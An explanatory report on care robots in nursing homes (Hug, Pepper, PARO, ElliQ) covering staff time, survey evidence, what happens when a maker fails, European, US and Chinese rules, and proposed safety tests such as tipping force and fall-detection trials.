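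The lifting robot, Hug, raises a person to their feet with a soft arm under each armpit. A worker had to bring it to the resident before using it, and it was too large for some rooms and corridors. Moving it could delay everyone else on the way, as Hundt (2024) explains in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* Allison mentions about 400 lifts a day, which seems to be the total for the home. If Hug added one minute to each lift, it would take up nearly seven hours of staff time a day.

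Wright tells Danely in *Relatives and Robots* that the care workers rejected the lifting robot Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots. More than 80% of the workers reported back pain, but they wanted to care for people with their own hands, and one said that the robot moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Lifting by hand also gave them a chance to joke and gossip with the resident.

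The Sakura care home used the robot Pepper to help with recreation. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, concludes that the robots were of little value to residents unless staff took part too. Suppose Pepper leads a 30-minute exercise class. If a worker spends ten minutes fetching it and starting it up, stays for the class, and then spends five minutes putting it away, the class takes 45 minutes of staff time, 15 more than if the worker had led it alone. Singing was an important part of life at the home, and the manager hoped that Pepper would perform local songs, but the home couldn't choose songs on the trial model.

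Other homes besides Sakura had trouble with Pepper. About 500 Japanese care homes were using the robot by 2018, according to the World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018). A SoftBank manager said some workers found Pepper difficult to set up and wanted it to obey voice commands and move around by itself.

PARO was more popular with residents, but it caused new disagreement among the staff. A resident with dementia, whom Wright calls Ito, grew so fond of the robot seal that she wanted to eat with it and take it back to her room, and she spoke to people less often. Some staff thought PARO was good for her, while others worried that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to withdraw.

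Hundt objects that the book reports what the staff thought about Ito but not what Ito herself thought. Ito may have found the lounge too noisy and been glad of an excuse to leave. In that case, taking PARO away and encouraging her to socialise would have made her life worse. Hundt can't know this either, but the criticism is fair, because the study relies mostly on staff to judge whether the robots helped residents.

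So the robots saved staff little time for other work. Wright says that moving and tending them replaced more skilled work, such as talking to residents and getting to know them. The manager decided that none of the three robots had saved enough labour, and Sakura didn't adopt them. Wright also interviewed robot companies and several other homes that had bought robots, and found substantial evidence that staff and residents had largely stopped using the robots within a few months. He doesn't give a count, so we can't tell how typical this was.

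The staff weren't against technology in general. They used iPads to keep records, and the home later adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted.

### Did Sakura give up too soon?

Six weeks may not be long enough to judge a lifting robot. *Investigating proficiency using a lift-type transfer support device for effective care* (2022) timed staff using one such robot, Hug, in a home that had just received it and in another that had used it for more than two years.

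| | New home, week 2 | New home, week 5 | Experienced home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per transfer with Hug | 4.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Share of transfers done with Hug | 13% | 30% | 97% |

By the fifth week, staff in the new home had become much faster but still took twice as long as the experienced staff. A home that stopped at six weeks would have put in most of the effort needed to learn but gained little from it.

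The timings come from only five residents. The new home had a Hug for each of its two participants, while staff in most homes would have to share one. A home that disliked Hug wouldn't have kept it for two years, so the experienced home may have suited the robot from the start. The table compares practised and unpractised users, so it doesn't show that Hug is faster than lifting by hand.

Practice would probably help less with Pepper. Staff can learn to start it up faster, but if residents only enjoy the class when a worker joins in, a worker still has to be there. A better conversational system might eventually change that, but staff would still have to clean the robot and put it away.

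### What happened in 857 nursing homes

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes. Of these, 26% had at least one robot, and some had more than one kind.

| Kind of robot | What it does | Share of homes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detects that someone has left their bed, fallen or needs help | 14.9% |
| Transfer | Helps staff to lift or move a person | 7.7% |
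| Mobility | Helps residents to move around, bathe or use the toilet | 5.3% |
| Communication | Provides comfort and interaction | 2.8% |

The last row represents about 24 homes. The study's main results are for robots of any kind, so they provide almost no evidence about robots like Pepper.

Comparing nursing homes with and without robots could mislead, because homes that can't find workers may buy robots for that reason. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in government subsidies to estimate how robots affected staffing. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many robots per nursing home and others few or none, and homes in the more generous prefectures were more likely to have a robot. The method depends on the assumption that the subsidies affected staffing only through the robots. This assumption is reasonable because prefectures with and without subsidies looked similar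 in other ways, but nobody can fully test it.

This method estimates that having a robot made managers 26 percentage points less likely to describe staff retention as a problem. That is a very large effect, since only about a third of managers reported the problem at all. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 50 points, so the true effect could be small. In the simple comparison, 31% of managers with robots and 33% of those without reported a problem.

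Homes also employed more people because of the robots, by the same method. Eggleston and colleagues put the increase at 28% for care workers and 39% for nurses. All of it was among non-regular staff, who have more flexible contracts, fewer benefits and often part-time hours. The researchers write that robots roughly doubled the number of non-regular care workers, but their model uses logarithms, so their estimate of 1.062 implies something larger:

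e^1.062 ≈ 2.9

Having a robot seems unlikely to make a home nearly triple its non-regular care staff, so the direction of this result is more credible than its size. The survey also didn't record hours worked. If a home replaces one full-time worker with two part-timers, its headcount goes up but residents may get no more care.

Wright argues that robots could make care work more precarious, and make it easier to hire migrant workers by reducing the need for language skills. Homes with robots were more likely to employ foreign staff (21% against 14%), which partly fits his concern, but the subsidy method gave no evidence that the robots caused the difference.

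A later survey, by Yong Suk Lee and others from the same group, covered 2020 to 2022. As Eggleston and colleagues summarise it, residents of homes with robots had fewer pressure ulcers and staff restrained them less often. These results are correlations, and well-run homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to prevent ulcers.

These studies can differ so much from Wright's mainly because a bed sensor needs little attention. It works while staff are elsewhere and can save them a walk down the corridor at night. Pepper is meant to hold people's attention, and at Sakura that took a member of staff as well. There are some exceptions. Eggleston and colleagues cite research in which communication robots eased the burden on night staff. In the British trial of Joy for All robot pets, which don't need anyone to lead a class, staff found residents' symptoms less disruptive to their work, according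 to Medical Xpress (2022).

### Where people want a robot, and where they don't

Many of the people Wangmo and colleagues interviewed in Switzerland preferred a robot helper to a companion. They suggested that Pepper could make beds, cook or help people to the toilet, but it can do hardly any of this. The staff at Sakura made a similar choice when they turned down Pepper and accepted the vacuum cleaners.

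Almost all the interviewees thought that a robot lacked something that care requires, and many feared that it would replace people. One relative imagined a nurse sending Pepper with the tea and staying behind to look at her phone. Another relative said she would be upset if a nurse her mother knew lost her job to a robot. A care worker, asked about receiving Pepper as a gift, said she would tell her family, "Instead of giving me a robot, come more often".

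Others suggested uses that would not reduce human contact. One relative said Pepper could entertain a group while the only carer in the room went to the toilet. This small job is realistic for a robot that can talk but can't lift, provided nobody in the group needs help in those few minutes.

American comments are similar. Liao, Jao and colleagues (2023), in *Use of a Humanoid Robot in Supporting Dementia Care*, analysed remarks from 194 people who had watched a three-minute video of Pepper. One family carer wrote that "human services should be done by humans" and that robots should do impersonal tasks such as cleaning and record keeping. Another, whose husband and mother had had dementia, thought a robot might have given her the peace of mind to leave them alone for short periods. Only 11 of the 194 were in the healthcare-worker group, so the study provides little evidence of what staff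 think.

All of these people were predicting what a robot would do, so their fears are a good reason to measure human contact but aren't evidence that robots reduce it.

### Has anyone measured the human contact?

No published study seems to have timed how long staff spend with residents before and after a talking robot arrives. The claims that such robots replace human contact and that they free staff to spend more time with people are therefore both untested.

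The CARESSES trial couldn't show how robots affect the work of care staff, because researchers supervised the robot while staff carried on as normal. The Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo couldn't show this either, because its participants lived at home.

There is slightly more evidence on robots that don't talk, and it is mixed. Earlier research by the team that timed Hug found that, in a home with long experience of the robot, staff talked more with residents during transfers when they used it, but transfers take up a few minutes of the day. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said they visited residents' rooms less often. Fewer visits are good for a resident who is asleep, but for one who is awake and lonely, they may be the loss that the Swiss interviewees feared. Some of them told Wangmo and colleagues that cameras would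 let staff decide from a distance whether a resident was worth a visit.

A care home could measure a robot's effect on staff work at fairly low cost. In the Hug study, an observer followed each worker through the day shift and recorded what they were doing minute by minute. Researchers could do the same before a talking robot such as Pepper arrives, a month later and after six months, in homes with and without the robot. They would need to record the time spent on conversation, physical care and the robot separately. They should also record relatives' visits, since a family may come less often if they think the robot is keeping their mother company.

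### When the maker goes out of business

A home that has reorganised its work around a robot also depends on the company behind it. Official support for Pepper has been uncertain since its developer, Aldebaran, went into liquidation in 2025. Existing robots didn't all stop working, but their batteries and motors gradually wear out and parts are getting harder to find. Pepper's tablet runs a version of Android from 2015 that no longer gets security fixes from Google, which is a concern because the robot has cameras and microphones and may stand in someone's bedroom. Outside developers can update an old Pepper's conversational system, as Studerus and colleagues did, but few care homes employ a programmer.

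A care provider can do several things before it buys or rents a robot:

- Disconnect the robot from the internet during the trial and write down what stops working.
- Ask for a contract that guarantees spare parts and security updates for a stated number of years. A bankrupt company may not honour it, so the home should also keep a spare battery, or rent the robot to limit what it can lose.
- Ask the maker to leave a copy of its software with a third party, who would release it if the company failed. This is only useful if somebody can maintain the software, so it makes more sense for a large chain or a public agency than for a single home.
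- Keep its own copy of residents' schedules and preferences, and agree in advance who will delete the recordings. Otherwise they may pass to whoever buys the company's assets.
- Write down how staff will do each of the robot's jobs without it, and have them practise.

The last of these is the most urgent if the robot reminds people to take their medication, because someone has to take over the reminders the same day. Staff will also need time for residents who miss the robot, as some Hyodol users did when their dolls were gone.

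## Safety rules and tests for a talking care robot

A company that sells a talking care robot in Europe has to make sure the robot won't easily tip over or run into people, but doesn't have to show that it makes anyone less lonely. Newer rules cover what such robots say. They mostly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and, in some places, to respond when a user mentions suicide.

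The table shows which European rules would apply to a hypothetical robot that is 1.4 m tall, weighs 40 kg and drives around a care home or a private flat. The robot chats using an LLM, reads faces, reminds people to take their medication and calls for help if someone falls.

| Rule | What it covers in this robot | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Physical hazards | Voluntary; a revision is at or near publication |
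| Machinery Directive | Physical hazards | In force until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Exploiting old age; reading workers' emotions | In force since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Telling people about the AI and the emotion recognition | In force since August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk duties for emotion recognition | Face reading | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
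| AI Act, high-risk duties for medical devices | Medical functions, if it has any | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

### Tipping and collisions

The closest safety standard is *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers hazards from batteries, collisions, navigation errors, wrong autonomous decisions and people not noticing the robot. Companies don't have to follow it, but doing so helps them show that they have met EU machinery law.

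ISO 13482 has been under revision for years. The draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), adds cybersecurity and data protection, and covers stationary robots as well as mobile ones. ISO's catalogue listed the final draft as awaiting approval in June 2026. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, from the testing company Intertek, already advertises a webinar on a 2026 European edition and names UL 3300 as the North American counterpart. A company designing a robot now would be wise to follow both the current and revised editions.

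The draft has separate clauses on stability while the robot is standing, travelling, carrying a load and being hit. We can estimate the first of these for the imagined robot. A sideways push starts to tip it when

F × h = m × g × b

where F is the force of the push, h its height above the floor, m the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, and b the horizontal distance from the robot's centre of mass to the edge of its base. If that distance is 20 cm and a resident pushes at a height of 1 m:

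F = 40 × 9.8 × 0.2 / 1.0 ≈ 78 newtons

The 40 kg robot starts to tip at a force of 78 newtons, about the weight of 8 kg. A woman who loses her balance and grabs its shoulder could easily pull harder than that, and the robot may then fall on her. If the wheels roll freely, the robot may slide away instead, which is not much safer. Mounting the battery low wouldn't change the force needed to start tipping the robot, but the robot would have to tilt further before it fell. A wider base would increase the force needed but make it harder to get past beds and walking frames.

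EU machinery law requires the company to plan for foreseeable misuse, and leaning on a solid object at shoulder height is among the most foreseeable misuses in a care home. The company must remove the hazard or reduce it by design before relying on guards or warnings, so printing "do not lean" on the robot is not enough by itself.

Collisions are harder to assess because there is less data on what injures an older person. A bump that is harmless to a healthy 40-year-old may knock over an 88-year-old resident and break her hip. ISO (2014) acknowledged that no exhaustive and internationally recognised pain or injury limits for collisions existed at the time, and its introduction suggested that future editions might include more complete figures for groups such as elderly people. Ten years later, the draft still left part of this problem to the manufacturer. For example, it refers to other standards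 for figures on how fast people's limbs approach a hazard, and adds in a footnote that users must consider whether these figures suit elderly people.

### The new machinery rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025). The regulation defines machinery as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application, which is broad enough to include most robots. But it excludes household appliances for domestic use and information technology equipment where other EU laws on electrical or radio equipment cover them. A company could argue that a small tabletop robot fits one of these exclusions, though the argument is much weaker for a 40 kg robot that drives around a care home.

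Several of the requirements matter for a talking robot:

- **Planned actions.** Where relevant, a machine designed to change its own behaviour must respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures or facial expressions, and tell its operators what it is going to do and why.
- **Limits on movement.** Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. If it learns new routes, it can't learn its way out of the front door.
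- **Lost connections.** With wireless control, a failed connection must not create a hazard. A robot that gets its instructions over WiFi therefore has to stop safely without it.
- **Emergency stop.** The control must be visible and quick to reach, unless it wouldn't reduce the risk. Releasing it must not restart the machine.

Designers could overlook what happens when someone knocks the emergency stop while falling. The wheels should stop, but the robot should still be able to call for help. The regulation requires the hazardous process to stop, so it seems to allow the microphone and phone link to keep working.

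It is unclear whether an LLM robot counts as "self-evolving", the regulation's term for machines that change their own behaviour. A robot that adjusts its speed or routes from experience probably does, but one whose model changes only when the company updates it may not, even if it stores notes about residents.

A European Parliament summary lists six categories of machinery that need an outside assessment, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. Companies can certify most other machinery themselves. If the software that stops a care robot from hitting people counted as such a component, the company couldn't certify it alone.

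The regulation also affects care homes that want to give an old Pepper a new conversational system. Anyone who modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer didn't plan takes on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a hazard that needs new protective measures. Changing only what the robot says shouldn't have this effect, but letting an LLM control the wheels might. The exemption for research machines is unlikely to help, because it covers temporary use in laboratories, not use in residents' bedrooms.

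### When the robot becomes a medical device

In both the EU and the United States, whether a robot counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products intended for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease, or compensating for a disability. It defines intended purpose by the label, the instructions and the sales material, among other things. US law excludes from its definition of a medical device software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

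The same robot can be a consumer product or a medical device, depending on how the manufacturer markets it. The examples below are only illustrations, and a regulator would look at the whole product.

| Claim in the brochure | Probable status |
|---|---|
| "Chats with you and reminds you when it's time for your tablets" | Consumer product |
| "Phones your daughter if you call for help" | Consumer product |
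| "Detects falls caused by your heart condition" | Medical device |
| "Reduces agitation in people with dementia" | Medical device |
| "Spots the early signs of depression" | Medical device |

A robot that gives reminders at times the user has set does little more than an alarm clock, but if it works out from the user's symptoms whether they should take another dose, it is much closer to providing treatment.

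Broadbent and colleagues describe ElliQ as "a consumer device and not a medical device" that isn't intended to detect, diagnose or treat medical conditions, but they suggest that it may contribute to better health through reminders, stimulation and less loneliness. This distinction is probably lawful, since loneliness is not a disease. It also means that ElliQ's makers don't have to show a medical regulator that the robot works as a treatment. PARO's manufacturer chose the medical device route in the United States, although PARO does far less than ElliQ.

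The boundary may become harder to maintain as these robots take on more health tasks. Broadbent and colleagues describe a weekly report that summarises a user's activity and highlights items for her doctor to review. If the company advertised the report for monitoring heart failure, that would be a medical claim. If the company says only that the report may be useful, the doctor may still use it to monitor heart failure without anyone having tested it for that purpose.

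Classifying a care robot as a medical device would bring closer scrutiny but also change which standards apply. ISO 13482 excludes robots that are medical devices, although its draft revision covers a robot with several intended uses if one of those uses is within the draft's scope.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, deals with the robot's behaviour more directly. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation if this materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. The law is therefore closer to the position of the Sharkeys, who judge a robot by its effects, in the dispute over whether deception has to be intentional.

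The legal threshold is still high. A robot doll that greets its user with "I waited for you all day" is probably lawful, even if the greeting makes her feel a bit guilty. A robot that begged a lonely man to keep paying for it until he couldn't afford to heat his flat might well break the law. Many cases fall in between, such as a woman who gradually stops going out because her robot seems sad when she leaves. To prove a breach, a regulator would need evidence that the robot changed her behaviour and that the change seriously harmed her or was likely to. Few companies or researchers collect such evidence.

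Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban wouldn't stop a care home's robot from reading residents' faces, but the home is also a workplace, and a carer helping a resident out of her chair will often be in the same picture. The designers need to make sure the software doesn't score the carer's mood too, especially if managers can see the results.

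Emotion recognition used on residents counts as high-risk. The company will have to manage risks, keep records, provide for human oversight, and use data that represent the people the system is for. The last duty could be hard to meet, because some models do much worse on older faces. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment moved them to December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

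The effects of the delay may last longer than 16 months, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that launches its robot in 2027 may be able to keep using the same face-reading software for years, though public authorities that use it have a separate deadline.

The definition of emotion recognition covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a robot that judges mood only from a transcript falls outside it. A speech-to-speech model that softens its voice when someone sounds tearful is harder to classify, because it may have no separate step that labels the person as sad. A manufacturer could avoid most of this uncertainty by leaving out face reading. Users might not lose much, since there is little evidence that face reading makes a robot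 a better companion.

A robot that calls for help could fall into another high-risk category, which includes AI that evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for dispatching emergency services. The category probably covers software that decides which of three fallen residents an ambulance should reach first, but not a robot that only phones a nurse.

Article 50 requires the company to design the robot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Anyone who uses emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it. People must get this information no later than the first interaction, so the law doesn't require the continual reminders that Scheutz proposed.

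Whether a robot is obviously a machine depends on the circumstances, including who its users are. A company could reasonably argue that a plastic robot on wheels is obviously a machine to most users, but some people with dementia will be confused. It isn't obvious to anyone that the robot reads their face. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on both high-risk classification and transparency. The final versions may settle some of these questions.

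The Omnibus also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, AI that acts as a safety component in a machine could have faced two overlapping sets of duties. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to such components. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which Taylor Wessing expects by August 2028 (*The EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The change affects the software that stops the robot from hitting people. The robot's face reading should stay under the AI Act because it is high-risk for a different reason.

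### Companion laws in New York, California and China

New York and California have passed laws on AI companions, and China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. All three were largely a response to chatbots on phones and computers, but none of their definitions requires a screen or excludes systems with a physical body.

| | New York | California | China (2025 draft) |
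|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since November 2025 | Since January 2026 | Draft; the final measures may differ |
| What it covers | AI that simulates a human-like relationship, remembers the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a personal dialogue | AI that gives human-like replies and can meet social needs over repeated conversations | Products and services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public |
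| Would it reach the imagined robot? | Yes, if it does all of these | Yes, probably | Yes, probably |
| Telling users it is AI | At the start, though not more than once a day, and every three hours in a long conversation | If a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human | Prominent notice, with further reminders if someone seems too dependent |
| Suicide risk | Detect it and refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service and publish the procedure | A person takes over the conversation and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
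| Special rules for older users | None | None; extra protection is for children | Emergency contacts; no imitation of relatives |

California's definition excludes some smart speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor produce replies likely to provoke an emotional response. A robot sold as a companion is unlikely to qualify for that exemption. New York's definition closely fits ElliQ, which starts conversations, remembers its users and asks how they are. The state's Office for the Aging gives ElliQ away, so the state supplies the kind of product its law regulates.

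The difference between New York's and California's disclosure rules may matter little for a robot. New York would require it to announce every three hours that it isn't human, which most users already know. In California, the company could argue that no notice is needed because the robot's body makes this clear.

The suicide provisions are more important. If a user says she wants to die, the American laws require the robot to direct her to a crisis service, but she still has to make the call. Under the Chinese draft, a person would take over the conversation and contact someone who knows her. That is more likely to bring help, but someone may read or hear a very private conversation, and the company would need trained staff on duty all night.

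China's draft is the only one of the three with rules specifically for older people. Providers would have to encourage older users to name an emergency contact, and would have to alert that contact if the user's life, health or property was in danger. The draft would also forbid services that imitate an older user's relatives. This would rule out a Pepper that spoke with the voice of the user's son, but it might not rule out a doll like Hyodol, which plays a generic grandchild. If the ban did cover Hyodol, its makers would have to abandon the character that many users in South Korea have become fond of.

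### What none of these rules tests

The imagined robot could meet every requirement above and still give a user bad advice about her heart medicine. ISO 13482 lists wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, but it mainly covers physical safety. According to a consumer guide from BSI, the British standards body, the 2014 edition doesn't cover ethical issues. The draft revision has a clause on mental stress, but a robot that causes no stress may still not be good for its user. A company may also comply with the AI Act even if its robot occasionally gives a false answer.

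Over-reliance gets even less attention. The Machinery Regulation focuses on misuse that makes the machine dangerous, such as leaning on it. It is less suited to protecting a man who stops wearing his alarm pendant because he assumes the robot will notice if he falls. Only the Chinese draft addresses emotional dependence, and its reminder after hours of conversation may do little for someone who talks to the robot for ten minutes, twenty times a day.

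The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires companies that sell robots to consumers to consider the risks to vulnerable users, including older people, and the effects of functions that learn or change. But it doesn't require a trial, so a company can assess these risks without following any users for six months.

We shouldn't expect the law to require proof that every consumer product improves wellbeing. Television companies don't have to prove that televisions make people happier, but they don't usually ask a health programme to pay for them as a remedy for loneliness either. A sensible compromise would be to let people buy a companion robot like any other gadget, but require trial evidence when public money pays for it or when staff give it to someone who can't easily refuse.

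### How often do trials record harm?

In medical research, an adverse event is anything bad that happens to a participant during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Investigators record these events in the treatment and control groups and compare them. A trial of a care robot could record and compare falls, distress, missed medication, false alarms and breaches of privacy in the same way.

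There seems to be no reliable count of how many social-robot trials report harm. Qiu and colleagues found such reporting rare in studies of LLM robots but don't give a percentage. Harm can also easily go unrecorded. The Queensland researchers noticed some residents' anger because they coded it from video, while the CARESSES team didn't report how often it had to step in.

Even a careful trial with no adverse events would prove less than it seems to. If nothing bad happens to n people, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). In a trial with 34 robot users, as in Tokyo:

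3 / 34 ≈ 9%

So a trial of that size could record no serious harm even if the robot seriously harmed one user in eleven. Researchers would need about 3,000 users with no serious harm to rule out a risk above one in 1,000. Few trials will be that large, but Hyodol alone has about 14,500 users. If the doll seriously harmed one in 1,000 of them, that would be 14 or 15 people, and nobody would necessarily connect the cases. Makers and public agencies therefore need to keep recording harm after the robot is on sale. Broadbent and colleagues also call for monitoring of negative outcomes.

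### A test before the robot moves in

No published framework covers everything this robot does, but the existing proposals fit together fairly well. ISO has test methods for static stability and collision injury. Qiu and colleagues want studies to report how often the robot falls back on a safe reply and how often a person has to intervene. They also want comparisons that show what the LLM adds, for example against a robot with scripted dialogue or a person doing the same task. The stages below combine these proposals with measures that suit the imagined robot.

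| Stage | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Laboratory | Force needed to tip it, stopping distance, force of a collision, behaviour when the connection fails |
| Test conversations | Unsafe answers about medication, falls and chest pain, as judged by a nurse or pharmacist |
| Several weeks in a care home, with staff watching | Missed and false alarms, time until a person arrives, missed reminders, how often staff step in |
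| Randomised trial of six months or more | Loneliness, contact with other people, staff time, and adverse events in every group |

The fall alarm needs more testing than a demonstration can provide. Suppose a care home wants to be 95% confident that the robot detects at least 95% of falls. If it really detected only 95%, the probability of detecting 59 in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

So the robot would have to detect 59 staged falls without missing one. The falls should include a slow slide off a bed, a fall behind a table and a fall in the dark. Actors fall differently from frail people, so the result would still somewhat overstate how well the robot detects real falls.

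Medication reminders need a strict standard because there are so many of them. With 100 residents and three reminders a day, the robot would give 54,000 in 180 days. If one in 1,000 failed, 54 doses might be late or missed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the drug and on how often staff already forget doses, so the trial should also count missed doses in the comparison group.

To measure over-reliance, researchers could ask users what they think would happen if they told the robot their chest hurt, then compare their answers with what the robot would do. They could also schedule a few days without the robot, while staff check on everyone, to see who misses medication or becomes distressed. This would reveal such problems before the robot breaks down.

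Software updates make safety testing harder. Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ's software changes every three or four weeks, so a six-month trial would cover six to nine versions. Freezing the software would keep the trial consistent, but the company might then leave known faults in place. It would be better to record the version in use, as Qiu and colleagues recommend for models and their instructions, and to repeat the test conversations after each update. If a new version gave more unsafe answers about medication, the company could withdraw it before it reached users.

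Before the trial, the care home and the company should also agree on what would make them stop it. This is much easier before anyone has paid for the robots or grown fond of them. One missed fall might be enough if the robot had replaced another alarm, but not if residents still had their pendant alarms.
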